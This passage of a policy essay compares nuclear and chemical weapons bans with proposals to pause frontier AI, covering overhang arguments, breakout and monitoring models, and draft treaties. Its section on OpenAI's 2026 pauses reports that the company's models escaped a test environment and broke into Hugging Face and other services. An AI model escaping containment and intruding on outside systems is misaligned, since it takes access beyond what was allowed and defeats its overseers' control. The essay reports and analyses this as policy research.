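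Dutch and German intelligence agencies went further in July 2025 and said Russia was increasingly using chloropicrin, a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces. The United States had already imposed sanctions on Russia over chloropicrin and tear gas, and the Kremlin had called those accusations "baseless", according to a Moscow Times report reprinted by IDSA (2025), an Indian defense institute. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites Ukrainian reports of more than 10,000 violations since 2022. Russia has also made accusations against Ukraine.

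The OPCW has not said who used the tear gas. Its team for identifying culprits has a mandate only for Syria, and the OPCW's head says members would have to decide to set up a team for another country. Britain disagrees and wants the staff to act under their existing powers. The staff also cannot open an investigation on their own initiative, which is why allegations from Sudan's civil war have so far led only to an exchange between governments. A nuclear ban would face the same enforcement problems in a more dangerous setting, and under both bans they are worst when the suspect is a great power.

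### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use, according to a U.S. government commentary. It has no inspectorate to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

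Some Soviet officials believed that the United States must be cheating too, which is what Schelling expected governments to assume about each other. The case is a strong argument against modelling a nuclear ban on the biological one. A nuclear program that stayed hidden for 15 years would give its owner a monopoly. But it would be harder to hide, because a vaccine plant and a germ weapons plant can look much the same from outside, while inspectors can test most innocent explanations for an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor.

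### Why no race followed

Schelling's premises about leftover capacity and hidden stocks fit chemical weapons even better than nuclear ones. Most industrial countries have what Ford would call an incidental capacity to make chemical weapons. Even a religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, made sarin and used it to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Syria hid weapons, and Russia probably kept some chemical agent.

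The war that Russia and Ukraine have fought since 2022 is a hard test of his premise that a major war makes rebuilding urgent. Russia once had the world's largest chemical arsenal, and both countries have the industry to make more chemical weapons. Yet after almost five years of fighting, there is no public evidence that either has rebuilt a stock of nerve agents for the battlefield, or that Ukraine has responded to Russia's use of chloropicrin with chemical weapons of its own.

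For chemical weapons, the argument fails at the fourth premise, that the first state to rebuild could coerce or disarm its rivals. No government could expect to do that with its first few tons of sarin. Without that advantage, states have no reason to prepare for a race to rearm or to plan which chemical plants to attack at the start of one. The sixth premise, that existing arsenals keep the peace, barely applies, since few governments relied on chemical weapons to prevent war between the great powers.

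The simplest explanation for this is that chemical weapons have limited military value. Gas caused only about 1 percent of military deaths in the First World War, despite heavy use. It depends on the wind and can poison ground that the attacker wants to cross. The Ghouta attack, among the deadliest chemical attacks of recent decades, killed more than 1,000 people, while the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000.

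Defenses further reduce the value of chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks, suits and detectors can survive an attack that would kill unprotected civilians, though the equipment slows them down. The treaty allows members to prepare such defenses, and the OPCW has trained Ukrainians and sent them detection equipment. A state that suspects cheating can therefore buy masks instead of rebuilding its own chemical weapons, so one violation need not set off another. States have no comparable defense against a nuclear explosion.

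Stigma is real but harder to measure. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of poison gas, and governments accused of using it today nearly always deny it. But stigma did not stop Iraq from gassing Iranian troops in the 1980s or killing thousands of its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja in 1988, and other countries did very little about either. Stigma may work best against weapons that have little military value anyway.

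The explanation that should most worry abolitionists is that states giving up chemical weapons could still rely on other weapons. The United States, Russia and India gave up their chemical stocks while keeping nuclear weapons, and South Korea, which had also declared a stock, had an American security guarantee. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, one reason was that the United States did not need them to deter anyone. But this explanation does not account for Iran, which had suffered more from gas than any other country in recent times, had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear protector, and still joined the CWC in 1997. The United States accuses it of working on chemicals that incapacitate people, but not of rebuilding a large arsenal.

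The cases where people have used chemical weapons since 1997 suggest that the ban holds elsewhere chiefly because there is so little to gain from breaking it. Syria gassed towns whose inhabitants had few masks and no way to retaliate. Assassins attacked individuals. In Ukraine the chemicals seem to serve mainly to drive soldiers out of trenches. In each case the user saw some advantage, and stigma did not stop it. Nuclear deterrence may have made it easier for the largest powers to give up their stocks, but so many causes worked together that one treaty is not enough to tell how much deterrence contributed.

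### What carries over to nuclear weapons

The CWC is good evidence that states can ban a weapon without closing the industry that could make it. Its rule that both the purpose and the quantity of a chemical must be legitimate would suit a nuclear ban, under which a civilian store of plutonium could be legal up to the amount its owner could justify. Verifying a nuclear ban should be easier in one way, because far fewer plants can make fissile material than toxic chemicals. Governments have never used the CWC's challenge inspections, which suggests that a right to search anywhere does little if they are afraid to invoke it. This strengthens Fetter's case for routine searches.

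The absence of an arms race after chemical breakouts does not carry over to nuclear weapons, because it depends on victims having other ways to respond. After a chemical breakout, they can protect their troops and respond with conventional forces, and some can threaten nuclear retaliation. After a nuclear breakout in a disarmed world, they would have fewer ways to protect themselves, and against a great power the only adequate response might be to rebuild their own nuclear weapons. The chemical ban survived even though Syria kept hidden bombs for 12 years, but a nuclear ban might not survive the discovery of as many warheads.

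Abolishing nuclear weapons might also weaken the chemical weapons ban. A state that had counted on nuclear weapons to deter a gas attack would need a substitute, and for some governments the cheapest would be chemical weapons of their own.

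## The argument that pausing AI builds up an overhang

A nuclear power that disarmed could at best rebuild roughly the arsenal it once had. Critics of a pause in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, think developers could soon build much more capable models after a pause than they had before it. Chips and the methods for using them would keep improving while developers held off training stronger models. When the pause ended, developers could apply several years of improvements at once. The capability they could quickly gain this way is called an overhang.

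The argument has four premises:

1. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause.
2. The pause ends, or somebody evades it.
3. Developers then quickly catch up with where they would have been.
4. Gaining capability quickly is more dangerous than gaining the same amount gradually.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people draw two conclusions from the overhang argument. Some say a pause would do more harm than good, and others say only that it would help less than it seems to. The second is much easier to defend, because even a little catching up after the pause would cancel some of the benefit.

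A hardware overhang consists of compute (chips, data centers and electricity) that exists but that developers are not yet allowed to use to train stronger models. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. A ban on large training runs would let both build up. A ban on new data centers would mostly prevent a hardware overhang, but researchers could still find better algorithms.

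The argument became prominent in 2023, when people first seriously proposed a pause. Most proposals restricted training but not chip development. Critics noted that the computing power per dollar of graphics chips had doubled about every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause even if nobody improved the software. The critics also expected safety research to stagnate if researchers had no stronger models to study.

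### A three-year pause in numbers

If compute doubles every six months during a three-year pause, developers end up with 2^6, or 64, times as much. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they end up 3^3, or 27, times as efficient. Together, these gains give developers about 1,700 times as much effective compute as they had at the start.

This does not mean that their next model would be 1,700 times as capable, because each further doubling of compute tends to bring a smaller improvement. The overhang argument is about how fast the increase comes, since developers would have gained the same factor of 1,700 without a pause, by doubling their effective compute every 3.3 months. If they instead worked through the whole backlog in one year, their effective compute would double about every five weeks.

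The factor of 64 is the weakest part of the example. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites research showing that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But much of that growth came from companies spending more and building more data centers. If spending stayed flat and chips improved only at the 2006–2021 rate, developers would have 2.3 times as much compute after three years, instead of 64 times as much.

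Algorithms might also improve more slowly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, notes that some improvements become possible or worthwhile only in large models, which developers could not train during a pause. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| What happens during the pause | Compute | Algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 64 times | 27 times | About 1,700 times |
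| Spending on compute stays flat | 2.3 times | 27 times | About 60 times |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve at half the usual rate | 2.3 times | 5.2 times | About 12 times |

### Why developers might not catch up

Better chips are useful for training only once someone has bought them and built a data center with enough electricity to run them. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by the research group Epoch AI, considers a government project with computing power equal to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI thinks a determined government could greatly speed up construction of the chip cluster but probably not of the power supply. If construction had stopped during a pause, developers would have trouble making up the lost time just by spending more.

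They might also have less to spend. According to the LessWrong post, a pause would reduce investment in chip design, factories, research and infrastructure, and discourage people from entering the field. One objection is that customers would still want to use existing models, so chip makers would still have buyers.

The size of this effect therefore depends on the kind of pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for slowing American AI development. The first is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. This would protect their revenue and give them a reason to keep buying chips, which they could switch to training as soon as the pause ended. Such a pause may therefore leave a larger hardware overhang than pauses that cost the industry more.

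Even developers with money and chips may need to run some experiments in sequence. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations, which would go better if the developer had completed one a tenth as large a year earlier. AI progress also leads to more progress, because new models speed up research and bring in money and data, and success attracts staff. A pause would interrupt all of this.

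Stein-Perlman describes two extreme possibilities. In one, developers return to the path they would have followed without a pause. In the other, they resume at their old rate, so a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. The answer also matters for another common objection, that a developer that paused alone would lose its lead. Critics can make both objections to the same pause, but faster catch-up would strengthen the overhang objection and weaken the other, because the developer would lose less of its lead.

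### Precedents in other technologies

There are few good examples of a technology whose progress stopped for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest among several hundred data series on technological progress is the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise much until 1963. During and after the Second World War, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once builders put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its earlier trend.

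Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, which improved without them. AI developers are among the main customers for the chips they use, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips, its most important input. A hardware overhang is therefore less likely in AI than in the case of the land speed record. But hardly anyone made a living from setting that record, whereas companies and governments would have enormous incentives to catch up in AI. The record's slow recovery is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI would recover.

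The historical evidence about how pauses end is better. In 1974 American scientists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed them the next year under strict guidelines, which regulators loosened only gradually. If governments ended an AI pause in the same way, raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, developers could not use the whole overhang at once. Stein-Perlman recommends that anyone who proposes a ceiling on training runs plan for what follows it, for example by letting the ceiling rise gradually. But a pause might still end suddenly, despite such a plan, if a court struck it down or a government abandoned it after a rival country made an alarming advance.

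### Whether speed is the danger

The case for the fourth premise is that safety researchers learn from working with successive generations of models, and that governments and companies need time to adapt to each. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable shortly before models become very dangerous, because by then researchers have better models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A pause that came years too early and ended in a rush would shorten this period in exchange for extra time earlier, when it was least useful.

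Suppose that without a pause, developers would take two years to get from fairly dangerous models to extremely dangerous ones. If an overhang let them do it in three months, researchers would lose 21 months with the models that mattered most. But if catching up still took two years, researchers would lose nothing and would keep the time gained from the pause. The LessWrong post makes this point and argues that developers probably could not use up a large overhang in a few months. It adds that people who worry most about a fast catch-up usually expect the last stage to be short even without a pause, so by their own estimate researchers would have less time to lose.

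Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, reject the premise more completely in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible so that the smartest models would always need most of the world's compute. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even such a model might discover more efficient algorithms and chips, and soon make it possible to run a thousand smarter-than-human AIs. Or, if training a model takes far more compute than running it, the chips used for training could run many copies as soon as training finished. In either case, progress might be sudden even without a pause.

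Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that building AIs sooner does not teach anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, and later set out to build far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the argument was an excuse, but Altman's motives do not affect whether it is true. Their point about sudden progress also partly weakens their case, since a breakthrough in algorithms would be more dangerous in a world with 64 times as many chips. This is less of a problem for the ban they want, which would cover computing infrastructure and research on algorithms as well as training.

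### Whether to pause hardware or software

The most detailed recent version of the overhang argument is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan to slow AI down. Under "Plan A", the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but continue to build up compute. Forethought, a research organization broadly sympathetic to the plan, estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040.

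The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an explosion about 5 times as fast. As compute grows, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (about 25 times as fast) and less than a day by 2040 (about 600 times as fast). More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start one.

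According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress after the agreement ended. The forum post *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* still listed whether a stockpile of unused compute would be dangerous as an open question.

Forethought thinks the seriousness of the problem depends on what would happen without the plan. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up could not make matters much worse. But if the risk of extinction were only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

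Plan A would also allow an algorithmic overhang to build up. Companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once.

Forethought therefore leans toward starting instead with a ban on new chip factories and data centers, while allowing software to improve slowly. If this turned out to be a mistake, countries could still build more compute later. Reversing Plan A would mean destroying valuable factories and data centers, which governments would be reluctant to do. But Forethought acknowledges that gaining capability from more compute is probably safer than gaining it from better software. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, while those with less may have to rely on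 smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. New algorithms are also easier to steal than data centers.

In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a pause that would halt data center construction. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht opposes it. In *Press Play To Continue*, he says AI methods currently use about as much compute as the world can supply, so there is little overhang. He also says progress is gradual and governments can keep track of the few companies with enough infrastructure to lead it. He does not want a pause to put these conditions at risk.

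In a published exchange about *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to his essay, Leicht said he expects a pause to cause investors heavy losses and lead developers to put some of their compute to other uses. But people would know by then that advanced AI was possible, and some would look for ways to build it that depend less on large data centers. This is nearly the opposite of a hardware overhang, because the danger would come from having too little compute in the places that governments watch. A ban on data centers would reduce the problem Forethought describes but might worsen the one Leicht describes.

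The reply to Leicht argues that a compute overhang matters little compared with the acceleration from removing humans from AI research. The overhang may be the much smaller effect, but the two would probably reinforce each other. AI systems that do research need compute to run, which is why the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to go faster with more compute.

### When growing compute makes a pause safer

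In Gan's model, growing compute can make a pause less dangerous if the pause comes early enough. The model covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and there would be a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lost control of AI.

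The danger in the model has two sources. "State hazard" comes from operating an AI model of a given capability, so it grows with the time spent at that level. "Step hazard" comes from moving to a more capable AI model, and depends on how much capability increases but not on how quickly.

Gan first assumes that safety research achieves nothing, to isolate the effect of growing compute. A lab pauses for the first 12 months while its compute quadruples. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the lab resumes at twice its original speed. It finishes after about 23 months instead of 18 by Gan's formula, so it makes up roughly 7 of the 12 months it lost. It therefore spends less time operating each of the dangerous later models.

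Gan adds up the danger as a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.386. The early pause raises H by 0.028, because the lab operates its first and safest model for an extra year, but lowers it by 0.201 later. This brings H down to about 1.213 and the probability of catastrophe down by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent.

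A later pause averts about as much risk, but waiting adds more because the lab is running a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel out for a 12-month pause that starts 12.8 months into the period, and any later pause of that length raises the risk.

The most questionable assumption is that step hazard does not depend on speed. This leaves out the main fear behind the overhang argument, that developers moving quickly will have less time to notice and fix problems. Gan acknowledges that a rapid catch-up could add risk if faster steps were more dangerous. If covering the same stretch of capability twice as fast were twice as dangerous, a rough calculation with Gan's other numbers suggests that the early pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Nobody has measured how the danger depends on speed, so it is impossible to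 tell from the model whether catching up would make a pause safer or more dangerous.

Gan also assumes that compute would keep doubling every six months whatever rules governments imposed. If a pause reduced investment, the lab would catch up more slowly, and both the modeled benefit and the danger critics fear would shrink. The 75 percent figure is also disputed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at between 5 and 10 percent.

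Useful safety research would matter much more than either effect. Gan fits the productivity of this research to another AI Futures Project judgment, which implies that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start, during which the lab moved its capability researchers' compute to safety, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the lab then developed AI no faster than it would have without the pause. A similar pause starting at month 1.5 would leave a risk of 20 percent if the lab then used all its extra research compute to catch up.

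The slower return to development suggests a way to control an overhang. A lab that restarted a year late would have four times as much compute, so it could keep to its original schedule using one-eighth of it instead of one-half. A regulator could limit the lab to that share for development and let it use the rest for customers or safety research. The overhang would still exist, but it would not speed up development unless the lab evaded the limit or the government lifted it.

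### Pausing early or late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favors a late pause. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die each day, and advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths, so a delay could lose many lives. Bostrom describes the best policy in many of his examples as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers move quickly until they have a system with human-level general abilities, then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

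The main reason is that researchers could learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months and slower progress after that.

Bostrom lists an overhang of compute, algorithms or both among 14 ways a pause could backfire. If either kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be explosive, and the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of this is.

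Bostrom and Gan seem to disagree about timing because they make different assumptions. Gan's 12.8-month threshold applies when researchers learn nothing during the pause and the lab keeps operating its latest model. Bostrom assumes that researchers learn a great deal and that the developer has not yet deployed the system at scale. In another version of Gan's model, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. The best time to start a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, only about 3 more than the 44.8 from pausing at the beginning. The best date depends mostly on how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

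### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The first real examples of a leading developer pausing came from OpenAI. In July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company temporarily slowed its scaling in response. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations were continuing.

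A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says this one covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI has since resumed training, but no public figures show how much progress it lost or how quickly it caught up.

The pauses were too short to test the overhang argument. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5 percent in two weeks and 4 percent in 11 days. OpenAI's competitors also kept working. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down.

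OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra model in mid-November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The pauses evidently did not push OpenAI far from the frontier, but nobody can tell from the ranking whether Astra would have come first without them. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. Even if OpenAI published its rate of progress before and after the pauses, outsiders would have trouble separating the effects of the lost weeks from those of the new safeguards.

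## Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails for AI

People who object to pausing AI often merge two claims. The overhang argument is that when a pause lawfully ends and everyone may train stronger models again, they might rush to do so, even if nobody could have violated the pause. The breakout argument is that one country might be tempted to violate the pause and train stronger models while the others still hold back, which is a risk even if the pause is permanent.

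The two problems also have different remedies. A regulator can control an overhang by letting training resume in steps, but only monitoring and the threat of a response can deter a violator. The problems are still connected, because chips that pile up during a pause would also speed up a violator's work.

Schelling's argument against a world without nuclear weapons is a breakout argument, and its basic structure also applies to AI. Countries that give up nuclear weapons or pause AI development keep some capacity to rebuild or resume. No government can be sure that its rivals will leave that capacity unused, and whoever uses it first may gain an advantage before the others can respond. For AI, that capacity would be data centers, researchers and existing models. In both cases the danger depends heavily on how much time the others have to respond.

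### A window that shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this window would change during a pause. In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because its progress would slow as the gap closed. At first, about 81 percent of that progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but later there is less to copy and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

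If both countries pause and comply, the gap in capability stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of a given research program every year. A follower that started cheating one year into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.61 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.74. At two years, the leader would appear to be as far ahead as on the first day but would have less than half as long to respond.

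Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, each country values a working agreement at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country does not respond in time. If it does respond, the result is an open race. Suppose that monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance of detecting the advance in time is

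1 − e^(−mw)

Cheating stops being worthwhile once this chance reaches about 32 percent, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. If the window halves, monitoring has to detect cheating twice as fast.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from the agreement and from a race.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
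|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspectors reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay them.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. By then, a cheat could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its own program after an alarm, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

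Gan also finds that requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research can make an agreement last longer, because it makes the agreement worth more to them and cheating less tempting. In the example, this added requirement keeps the agreement going until month 25.5.

### What the dates are worth

All of these dates follow from illustrative inputs. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values the two countries place on survival and strategic control, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable result is that a violator needs less time as compute grows, if everything else stays the same.

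Even the direction could change in practice. Monitoring might become cheaper during a pause as inspectors gained experience. A pause might also discourage investment in chips, so compute might grow more slowly than Gan assumes. On the other hand, Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, and a government might care more about the secrets it would have to show inspectors.

The model's standard of deterrence is also low. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a government that calculates as those in Gan's model do, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. A country that wanted to reduce that chance to 10 percent would need about six times as much monitoring.

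A more basic problem is that the violator may gain only a temporary lead. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower does pass the leader, but the leader's research is so much faster that it is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Schelling's fourth premise has the same weakness, since a brief nuclear monopoly is worth having only if its owner can do something lasting with it.

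Closely matched rivals have less time. Even at the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, two such countries could never sustain an agreement, but they could begin one at half that cost.

### Two plans for an agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that would cover algorithms as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that could hold back AI much smarter than humans for decades if necessary. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Some well-known models had already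 exceeded the upper limit, including China's DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24.

The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. People could keep using existing AI.

Limits on training alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect any fixed limit to go out of date for this reason and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. MIRI's draft also lets the parties change the limits, but it restricts research into better algorithms too, with interviews and whistle-blowers to help enforce the restriction.

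This would slow the growth of an algorithmic overhang. It would have less effect on Gan's clock, which depends on the total amount of compute a violator could use. If the number of monitored chips kept growing, then the later a government expelled the inspectors, the more chips it would have. To stop the clock completely, the parties would have to stop adding chips as well as monitor the ones they have.

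Scher and colleagues think that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead under the plan.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI development continue, but slowly. In the project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan describes the later part of the plan as a pause from 2035 to 2040, with AI at the level of top human experts. All AI research would be public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders.

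Openness would make it hard for anyone to gain a lead from a secret algorithm while the deal held. It would also make the rivals more alike, which in Gan's model shortens the window. If two countries were equal and a breakout needed a 12-month lead to be decisive, the agreement would end after 12.4 months. None of Gan's examples lasts much beyond month 32, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months. This does not show that Plan A would fail, because most of the examples assume a pause of only 36 months, but the plan would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other deterrent.

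An AI pause has another deterrent, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that each side could destroy the other's computing power. This is almost the reverse of Schelling's advice to protect and disperse standby plants. But an attack on data centers, unlike one on a disarmed state's bomb factories, would leave the victim's missiles in place, and the victim could use them to destroy the attacker's data centers in return. Exposed data centers are therefore less dangerous than exposed bomb factories, at least while both countries can still retaliate by other means.

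### Whether the leader can afford to slow down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a pause but wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

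Amodei's alternative combines rules at home with pressure on rivals. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their models safer. He wanted democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek whatever verifiable agreement they could reach with authoritarian ones. He now proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. He also supports keeping export controls on China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

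Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably unavoidable. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. An agreement between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

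Gan's results suggest that how a country slows down matters if its rival keeps racing. If both race at full speed, the model gives an 80 percent chance of global catastrophe. A rule that makes researchers use older models, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, raises the risk to 87 percent because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute throughout, while giving safety research 25 percent, lowers the risk to 41 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both have finished, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 97 percent with the older models and 86 percent with the compute limit.

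Forethought, the research organization that criticized Plan A's growing stock of chips, thinks the United States has room to slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its roughly ninefold lead over China in AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The United States could use some of its lead to improve safety and security and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own compute.

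The gap in chips may also widen. In Senate testimony on June 11, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

A large lead in compute weakens the breakout argument in one way, because a leader that can restart quickly has a more effective threat. But it also gives the follower less reason to keep an agreement. In Gan's main example, each country would end up with half the strategic control after an open race. If the leader would get 60 percent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. The lead that makes it easier for the United States to slow down could therefore make a treaty harder to sustain, unless China got something else in return.

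### A known weapon and an unknown frontier

A state that rebuilds a nuclear weapon knows roughly what it will get, whereas a developer that secretly resumed training would be trying to make something nobody had made before. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

This uncertainty should make deliberate cheating less attractive. Suppose that, in Gan's game, a secret advance has a probability q of being decisive and otherwise leads to an open race. Even without any monitoring, cheating is then worth

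3.2q + 1.0(1 − q)

which is more than the 2.5 from cooperating only if q is above about 68 percent. A government that was less confident than that would do better to keep the agreement.

But uncertainty also makes fear harder to dispel. Governments know what it means to have no nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on AI training is partly a guess, and one set too high might allow a dangerous model without any violation. There is also no known ceiling on what a violator might gain. This uncertainty weakens the claim that a country would break out for a calculated advantage, but strengthens the claim that it might do so out of fear of what its rival was about to discover.

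### Skills that decay and compute that grows

Nuclear rearmament gets slower as time passes, whereas breaking out of an AI pause gets faster. If nobody maintains a nuclear weapons complex, the skills needed to run it are lost, so rebuilding takes longer with each year and other countries have more time to respond.

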